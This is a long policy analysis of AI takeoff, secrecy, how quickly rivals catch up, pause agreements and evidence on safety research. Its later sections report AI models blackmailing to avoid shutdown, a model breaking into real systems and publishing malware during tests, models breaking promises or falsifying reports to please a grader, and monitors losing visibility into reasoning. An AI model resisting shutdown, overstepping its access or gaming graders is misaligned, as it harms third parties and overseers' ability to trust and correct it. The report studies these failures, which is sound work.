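Public tests can miss a takeoff that begins with unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used them and how fast it was progressing. The report's summary gives no figure for how far ahead of public models these were.

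According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to check, the internal agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment. They were therefore already doing substantial engineering work, and their weakness was similar to one METR later found in public models.

The companies took part voluntarily. They could not veto the report, but they could withhold non-public information, and any of them could have left without the public finding out. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities, although such comparisons would have helped outsiders judge who was ahead. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

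METR's later work at Anthropic went deeper, but the public saw less of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information could speed up other developers.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two and called a speedup above two "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already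 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be how long successive, equal gains in capability take while the supply of chips grows at its usual rate. Other observations would show whether the weaknesses that now slow AI research are disappearing.

| What to watch | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is slow | Who can see it |
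|---|---|---|---|
| Time between equal gains in capability | Keeps shrinking | Levels off or lengthens | The company, and others if it publishes |
| Success on ordinary research work | Catches up with benchmark results | Stays far behind | Mostly the company |
| Choice of research problems | AI's choices lead to better results than experts' | Experts still choose better | Outside testers, but only for models they can use |
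| Effect of extra AI labour when chips are scarce | Research still speeds up | Researchers wait for experiments | The company |

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider a long timeline if AI either completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. The first has arguably happened already. METR reports that agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take a person weeks. The second would be much harder for outsiders to detect.

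Secrecy would hide most of what the table lists, but companies can publish some of it without revealing their methods. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. These curves would help show whether progress was accelerating, but they leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could make a large advance there without any change in its pretraining loss.

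If a company kept both its models and its measurements secret, outsiders might not notice a takeoff until the company's next release. If that release came three months into a nine-month takeoff, a third of the takeoff would already be over. Confidential reports could alert a regulator sooner, provided that the company measured its acceleration honestly and inspectors could check the figures.

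## How quickly rivals catch up

A company that hid the first three months of a takeoff would gain a lasting advantage only if its rivals could neither copy its progress nor make the same progress on their own. The case for a secret lead is strongest if the lead lasts about two years. In 2026, freely downloadable models were about three to seven months behind the best closed ones on most measures, though those figures exclude anything companies keep secret.

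### Six ways to lose a lead

| Route | What the rival gains | What secrecy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Methods, code and results | Stop it, if everyone at the company complies |
| Imitation of released models | Outputs to train on and a working example to study | Little, unless the company restricts access to the model |
| Staff moves | Knowledge of what worked and what failed | Slow it, if each employee knows less |
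| Theft | Methods or whole models | Slow it, at some cost in speed |
| Independent discovery | Nothing from the leader | Nothing |
| Knowing that something is possible | A reason to try and to keep trying | Help only if no rumour gets out |

An engineer who changes jobs without taking any documents can still remember which approaches failed, so the new employer needn't try them. Publication may also reveal more than its authors intend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

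### How far behind released models are

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it. Researchers often measure the spread of AI capabilities by how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, which people can use only through the developer.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lagged Claude Fable 5.1 by 93 days. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

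Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, using its own index of general capability. An average depends less on the date of measurement than a single measurement does.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index as the best closed models had six to seven months before. That was before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier found, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that two older open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

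The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public data but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

Even a lead of a few months can be useful. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. Both models can build complete cyberattacks on their own. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But Anthropic's testers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64 percent of the time with simple techniques, so attackers could now get much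 of the same help from GLM-5.3.

### Why a lag in releases is not a lag in research

These measurements cover only models that companies have released. Suppose the leader uses a new model privately for four months before releasing it, and a rival releases an equally good one three months after that. The lag in releases is three months. If the rival released its model as soon as it was ready, the lag in research was seven months, but if it first used the model privately for six months, the lag was only one month.

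Leading developers do hold models back. On October 6, OpenAI released 712 mathematics papers. *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, calls the model behind them unreleased and suggests it may be better than Claude at proving theorems. Raschka's method would not count such a model until the public could use it.

A rival can also match the scores of a leader's model without matching the leader's ability to make the next advance. If the rival trained its model on the leader's outputs, the model may give similar answers without the rival having learned how to build a better one.

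Frontier developers also compete with each other, not only with open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at the top of Epoch AI's general index. Neither company had a measurable lead in released models, though either could have had one with unreleased models.

### Two mathematical results

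Mathematics offers a rare view of what unreleased models can do, because companies publish the results even when they withhold the model. Two cases from 2026 suggest that a lead in research can also be short.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a 1999 conjecture that any method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for a formula with n variables, where c is some constant above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced in late October that the hypothesis was false, and that Anthropic then released its own proof. Two other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

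According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model found the central algorithm on October 16, about ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Neither company therefore needed the other's paper to find the result. Perfect secrecy at either company would have kept the result from the other for a few weeks at most. The two efforts may still have influenced each other, since OpenAI's 712 papers had just shown how much mathematics an AI model could do.

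By contrast, OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the rumours that Ding describes. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents then found the solution in 88 hours.

The credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

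If OpenAI is right, a rumour was enough to remove a rival's head start within days. If Buckmaster is right, information about the method also leaked, and better security might have protected it for longer. Either way, researchers who use a competitor's AI tools have to trust that competitor with their ideas.

AI advances may not spread quite this fast. A mathematical problem has an exact statement and a computer can check a proof, but news that a competitor has a better model doesn't reveal which change made it better, and testing each possibility may take a long training run. The cases are most useful as evidence against a plan that depends on several companies with similar models remaining unaware of the same discovery for years.

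### A rival that learns from the leader

Gan adds a foreign rival to the takeoff model described earlier. The rival's progress has two parts:

speed of the rival = own research + δ × (leader's capability − rival's capability).

The diffusion rate δ is the share of the gap that the rival closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan sets it at 10.6 percent. At the start of the takeoff period, the rival is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion.

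If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. If its own research advances at a constant speed a and the initial gap is G, catching up takes

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

The lags above therefore differ from leads in the sense used here. A rival that is now where the leader was six months ago could need a year to reach the leader's current position.

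Gan inferred the 81 percent rather than measuring it. The AI Futures Project suggested the 12 months and a lag of four to eight months, and Gan worked out how much diffusion would make these figures consistent. In a simpler version with constant research speeds, diffusion accounts for 94 percent of the rival's progress if the lag is four months but only 58 percent if it is eight.

The 81 percent may be too high for China. It implies that the rival's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so such a rival would have only 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. But Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022 and 72 percent to the United States. At that ratio, about one to seven, China's own research would run at about 37 percent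 of the leader's speed. For rivals near that level, Gan finds that diffusion supplies 41 to 61 percent of the progress and that catching up takes about 8 to 9 months. National totals are only a rough guide to the computing power of each country's leading project, but the correction would shorten the longest safe pause by several months.

### Why a pause becomes harder to enforce

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing chips. A rival that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has more computing power and catches up faster. In Gan's model, catching up takes 12 months if the rival starts cheating immediately, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

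Inspectors have to catch the cheating within that time, while the leader can still respond. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and isn't caught gets 3.2, while one that is caught ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught reaches about 32 percent, because

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5.

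The less time inspectors have, the faster they must work to keep the same chance of catching a cheat, and the more monitoring costs. No country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement over a race. In Gan's example, the cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the rival needs only 6.9 months to catch up.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
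| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The rival is six months behind but has equal computing power and copies nothing | It never holds |

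The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, much longer than any of these. Such a treaty would need much cheaper monitoring, faster responses or a limit on new chips. Computing power may grow somewhat more slowly than Gan assumes, which would help. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence to guide them, so the dates illustrate how an agreement could weaken but don't predict when one would fail. The example may overstate what a rival would gain by cheating. If the leader restarted after the planned 36 months, a rival that had overtaken it would still finish the takeoff second, so the rival would benefit only if its temporary lead were useful in itself. On the other hand, the 32 percent is only enough to make cheating unprofitable on average.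 A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and few governments would consider that secure.

The threat to restart must also be believable. If a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as it does in Gan's main scenario, the leader might prefer to let a rival that cheats get ahead. When Gan replaces the example's milder risks with those of the main scenario, the threat becomes believable only after both countries have done about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

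### Domestic limits with a rival abroad

A country that cannot get an agreement might limit its own companies instead. In Gan's model, if there is no foreign rival, the AI Futures Project's cap on monthly risk lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and its older-model rule for research lowers it to 68 percent. If a foreign rival is racing, both limits raise the global risk.

| Policy in the leading country | Global risk if the danger ends when one country finishes | Global risk if it continues until both finish |
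|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| A quarter of computing power for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 12-month pause for safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |

The cap and the older-model rule slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when systems are most dangerous. This gives the rival time to catch up, so the world spends longer with two highly capable and poorly understood systems. A pause at the beginning delays the leader while both countries' systems are weaker, and a fixed limit on research spreads the delay over the whole takeoff.

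A rival also rules out the slowest domestic limits. If companies followed Gan's common rule and used only 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research, a racing rival would overtake them after about 14 months. To stay ahead, they would have to use at least 0.85 percent. If safety research stays at its usual level, the best share is 2.5 percent, which leaves a global risk of 57 percent.

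The last column matters a great deal because the lower figures assume that whichever country finishes first can protect the world from the other's AI, for example by using its own systems defensively. If it can't, a leader that pauses alone gains very little, because the rival eventually builds the same dangerous systems after less safety research.

### What security can protect

Tighter security could slow theft and leaks, and restrictions on who may use a model could slow imitation. In Gan's model, halving diffusion increases the time a rival needs to catch up from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader uses the extra time to pause longer, the global risk falls from 29 to 18 percent, assuming that the danger ends when one country finishes. If the leader still pauses for only 12 months, the risk falls to 25 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the longer pause.

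Gan leaves out how much security would slow the leader. Aschenbrenner accepted that a well-guarded project might run at 90 percent of full speed, which would delay the end of Gan's 18-month takeoff by about 1.2 months. That delay is worth accepting if security halves diffusion. If security cuts diffusion by only a tenth, which adds about 0.6 months to the rival's catch-up time, the leader would probably do better without it. Nobody has measured which estimate is closer to the truth, and security does not stop rivals from making the same discoveries independently.

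Restricting imitation has had uncertain results so far. The columnist She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes a campaign against distillation (training on a competitor's outputs). Three American security agencies took part, and OpenAI published a report on its countermeasures. Chinese companies released no major models for about two months, and some observers concluded that the companies had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had attributed the success of the previous model, Kimi K3, to original changes in the model's design.

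Raschka's figures fit that explanation. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The lag should have grown if copying had been essential and the campaign had stopped it. But Moonshot could have collected outputs before the campaign or found ways around it, so one release is not enough to confirm the explanation.

Restricting access to a model keeps it from outside safety researchers and defenders as well as from rivals.

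### What export controls can slow

Export controls on chips mainly slow a rival's own research, which security cannot do. They also limit how quickly the rival can use the leader's methods, though they do not stop it from learning them. In Gan's model, cutting the speed of the rival's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time to 13.5 months, and lowers the global risk from 29 to 24 percent if the leader pauses for longer.

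Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Moonshot still planned to release the model's weights, which would let other organisations run it on their own chips. A chip shortage can therefore give a company another reason to publish its weights, and anyone can then use the model, including criminals and competitors.

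Chinese companies have stayed within a few months of the best released models despite the chip shortage. The shortage could matter more during a takeoff, when a company would need chips to run large numbers of AI researchers as well as their experiments. If so, chip controls would slow a rival most when the leader most needed time. But they would also give the rival a strong reason to make its own chips, and a country that succeeded would be harder to slow later.

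### What a leader should want to spread

A leader that fears its rival's AI has good reason to share its safety research. In Gan's model, if the danger continues until both countries finish, a long pause by the leader leaves a 94 percent risk when the rival relies on its own weaker safety research. The risk falls to 47 percent if the rival also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

This is a much larger reduction than Gan finds for any measure that slows the rival down. It requires safety methods the leader can explain without revealing how to build a stronger model, and a rival willing to use them. A government that classified all its AI research would protect its training methods but prevent its rival from learning how to build safer systems.

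## Whether safety work can keep systems under control

Pausing to develop safety methods, or sharing them with a rival, helps only if the methods work. In Gan's takeoff model, a month of safety research at the usual share of computing power removes 8.3 percent of the hazard from every later AI model. That figure is based on a guess by the AI Futures Project. If the true figure is much lower, a year's delay gives a rival time to catch up and leaves people exposed to dangerous systems for longer.

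### When slowing down adds risk

Gan, following Bostrom, calls the danger of running a model "state hazard" and the danger of training a stronger one "step hazard". State hazard builds up every month the model runs. Step hazard depends on how far capability advances and is the same whether the advance takes a month or a year.

Suppose a company's route to superintelligence carries a cumulative hazard of 0.6 from running models and 0.6 from training stronger ones. The total is 1.2, so the probability of catastrophe is 70 percent. If the company takes twice as long and learns nothing from the extra time, the hazard from running models doubles to 1.2 and the probability rises to 83 percent. The delay is worthwhile only if safety research cuts the new total of 1.8 by more than a third. If it halves the total, the probability falls to 59 percent.

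For a short pause, after which the company carries on as it would have done, Gan finds that

hazard saved per month = m × A − w.

In the expression mA − w, m is the protection that a month of research adds, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of running the current model for a month. At the start of the takeoff, its value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 16 of an 18-month takeoff, it is negative because the current model has become dangerous to run and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce.

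Gan also works out what happens if safety research achieves nothing at all:

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% |
| Only 7.7% of computing power for capability research | 80% |
| Only older models for research | 92% |
| 12-month pause at the start | 70% |

The older-model rule does worst because most of its delay comes near the end. The early pause helps a little, even though nobody learns anything from it, because the company keeps adding chips while it waits and so gets through the dangerous later levels faster when it resumes. A pause that began after about month 13 would add risk. Gan's model assumes that a sudden burst of progress is no more dangerous than the same progress spread over more months. If that assumption is wrong, even the early pause could add risk.

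### A risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator might want to promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed a fixed ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines how productive safety research must be for a regulator to keep both promises.

Gan sets the ceiling on the hazard rate at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety research, running the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, and a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. To bring the hazard down to the ceiling, safety researchers need to halve it at least 5.8 times before the takeoff ends.

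At the usual 5 percent share of computing power, one halving takes about eight months. Using all the computing power for safety is 20 times as much, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so researchers learn only 2.7 times as fast and a halving takes 2.9 months. With less rounding, the shortest possible time is therefore

5.84 × 2.94 ≈ 17.2 months.

The takeoff would last 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30. If research were half as productive, the halvings would take twice as long. The lowest productivity that could work is therefore

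17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57

of the value that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's guess. Below that, no policy can keep both promises. Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the final model.

### Learning first

Gan's learn-then-replay policy comes close to this limit. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and trains no stronger models. It then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so work that would have taken half of it takes an eighth. The other seven eighths go to safety research until the takeoff ends in month 30.

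This policy requires a productivity of 0.69. Most of the extra productivity is needed to cover the danger of the last training step, which adds one more halving. At that productivity, researchers achieve about 2.8 halvings in the first year and four more over the next 18 months. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent.

The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent because the early research keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of the 30 months, and the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for the whole period, the risk would be 77 percent.

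Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, but most of the five-year value comes later, when models are better and chips more plentiful. Gan doesn't say how a company with no paying customers would cover its costs for those 30 months. A government would probably have to pay.

Better evidence about safety research would make the promises cheaper:

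| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it keep both promises? | Five-year services lost | Remaining risk at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | | |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Gan's results do not settle it | | |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

In the last row, the company needs only 7.5 months of learning and can then serve customers with about 39 percent of its computing power.

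If a regulator imposed the ceiling and safety research proved less productive than expected, it would have to accept either a longer delay or a risk above the ceiling. In Gan's simulations, a ceiling that causes a year's delay at the fitted productivity causes a delay of 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A rule that fixes the shares of computing power keeps the dates the same however productive the research is, but the risk then depends on how well the research goes.

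### What learning first assumes

Learn-then-replay works because everything researchers learn from the first model still protects people from the last one. If half of that knowledge stopped applying as models improved, the policy would work only if safety research were more productive than Gan's fitted value indicates.

If safety knowledge carries over poorly, the best time to pause can also change. Under Gan's usual assumptions, a 12-month safety pause works best at the beginning, cutting the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If half the knowledge is lost and research on the strongest models is three times as productive, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately. This supports Amodei's view that researchers can learn more from capable models than they could have learned in 2023, but the gain from waiting is small.

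Learn-then-replay also depends on the takeoff model's other assumptions, on companies obeying the rule, and on somebody being able to measure the monthly hazard. There is now some evidence about only two of its assumptions, carry-over and measurement.

### What alignment training has achieved

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this kind of behaviour. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

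A cut from 22 to 1 percent is about four and a half halvings, not far from the 5.8 that Gan's ceiling requires. But the cut is in a few kinds of misbehaviour on tests that researchers designed, and nobody knows how the rate of misbehaviour on these tests relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

The researchers got a similar improvement from a very different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This set used about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. The result is encouraging because the training worked in situations unlike the ones it covered.

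Training directly on scenarios like the test was less successful. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. A regulator that judged safety by a company's test scores could therefore reward the less useful method.

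AI systems may also speed up safety research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, found fixes for all ten kinds of alignment failure it worked on. Each fix improved scores on public benchmarks without making the model less capable. If this continues, safety research could quickly become more productive during a takeoff, when companies most need it. But Claude designed the fixes to improve benchmark scores, so, like training on the test, they may raise scores without correcting the underlying problem.

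New failures also keep appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in frontier models acting on their own, including sabotaging code and assisting with fraud.

### Models that entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside contractor's mistake in setting up the tests gave them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

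Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its later analysis found that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

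Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this serious. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether it was real or simulated. It has since added one, which will help with similar cases but not with situations nobody has thought to test.

The same assessment includes a simulated version of the task, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found some evidence that extra alignment training helped, though it could not identify a single cause of the original behaviour. It also found no sign that the models had hidden their actions, worked together or pursued goals beyond the task. The lower rate is still high, and Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts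 the models' real-world behaviour.

These incidents also show that a pause would not eliminate the risk of running models, because safety researchers would still have to run them. The models broke in during tests of how dangerous they were.

### Whether good behaviour is genuine

Companies train models partly by having an automated grader score their answers. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

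*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, made two copies of OpenAI's o3 model from each of several stages of its training. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other on documents saying the opposite. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a coding task where breaking the promise was the way to finish.

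| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed wishes grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers found a similar pattern when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report. Across 14 tests of harmless coding-style choices, the grader's influence rose on average during training, while conflicts between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law had about the same effect as before.

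These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the result does not show that released models behave this way. The increase was also weaker in some of the coding tests. But the late version looked very honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and an ordinary safety test would have revealed few problems. If models become more like this as companies train them longer, good test results will be weaker evidence of how they behave when nobody is grading them.

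### Seeing what models are doing

Researchers can partly get round this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described this as a promising but imperfect way to catch a model that intends to misbehave, and warned that it might not last. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

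Other methods can fill some of the gap. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model instead of the text it produces. Højmark and colleagues cite one such monitor, which found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking a grader into account in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, although the model had not mentioned one in writing. Anthropic used similar methods on the Mythos 5 incident, but they gave only weak evidence about whether the model's statements matched its internal state. Blocking harmful actions directly may be more dependable for now. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

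In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. The true hazard could therefore fall while estimates of it became less reliable. A regulator with a risk ceiling would then have to leave a wider margin for error or rely on rules about computing power, which inspectors can check without judging a model's intentions.

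The evidence supports modest confidence that researchers can reduce a failure once they have found it, but much less confidence that they will find the important failures in time. A regulator could not use this evidence to rule out a productivity below Gan's 0.57, because nobody has worked out how to convert test results into a monthly chance of catastrophe.

### How secrecy affects safety research

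Secrecy could make safety research less productive by keeping out people who might notice mistakes. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some runs that had internet access, including the fourth incident. The company found these runs while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside investigation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

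Companies also learn from each other's failures. After OpenAI disclosed how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic built a test based partly on that incident and ran it on its own models. It could not have done so if OpenAI had kept the details secret. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its explanation, which it had already corrected once.

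Outside review is less useful when the reviewers see only what the company has written. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that severe, unknown misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general was very unlikely, but accepted that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review, but did neither. Reviewers who rely on a company's report can find weak arguments in it but not incidents the company has overlooked. METR's agreement to investigate the break-ins is much better, since it covers transcripts from other periods and lets employees share confidential information.

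Apart from the risk of helping attackers, a good reason to keep some safety research secret is that publishing a test can spoil it. Descriptions of the test may end up in the training data of later models. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training came before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that the scenario could not be in that training data. A company that published every test would have to keep inventing new ones.

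It is hard to write a simple rule in favour of publishing safety research. The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, with only published work counting towards it. Publication lets outsiders check that the work is about safety, which is otherwise difficult because safety research can look much like capability research. But a company would get no credit for work too sensitive to release, and might do less of it.

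Companies can avoid some of these drawbacks by sharing selectively. OpenAI let Apollo's researchers study unreleased versions of o3 and publish what they found. A company could also publish its general methods and the failures it has already fixed, but show unused tests and unfixed weaknesses only to trusted reviewers.

Nobody has measured how much secrecy slows safety research, but even a moderate loss could matter. If research would otherwise match Gan's fitted productivity and secrecy made it a third less productive, its productivity would fall to 0.67, just below the 0.69 required for learn-then-replay. Secrecy might still be worthwhile if it held off a rival long enough for the company to make up the loss with more research. In Gan's model, offsetting a one-third loss takes 50% more time, so 12 months of safety research would become 18.

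## Testing the strategies in eight possible futures

Different combinations of takeoff speed, diffusion and controllability can favour different strategies. A secret lead may fail in a future where a shared slowdown works, and vice versa. RDM is designed to find such cases, but nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of how fast AI developers should move or how much they should keep secret.

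### What researchers have tried so far

The closest precedent is a pilot study of government preparedness, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. In it, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked which abilities a government would need in an AI crisis, such as the ability to contain a model already in use. They covered loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each of these four threats, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and collected a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They aimed for varied scenarios rather than likely ones. An earlier American planning exercise had used 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, which skewed its list of what the country needed.

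The researchers then rated each ability in each scenario and applied several decision rules to the ratings. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted an ability only where it would stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions would do so in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model would do so in 32 percent and ranked first. The team had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, at most twice each, and treats the rankings as tentative. The pilot used no computer model and did not compare different speeds or levels of secrecy.

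Mengesha had earlier proposed using RDM to test companies' safety policies against hundreds of futures, but did not run such a test. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends the simpler check of writing a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. Many proposals fail this check. Writing the story can expose a missing step in a plan, but each story covers only one future.

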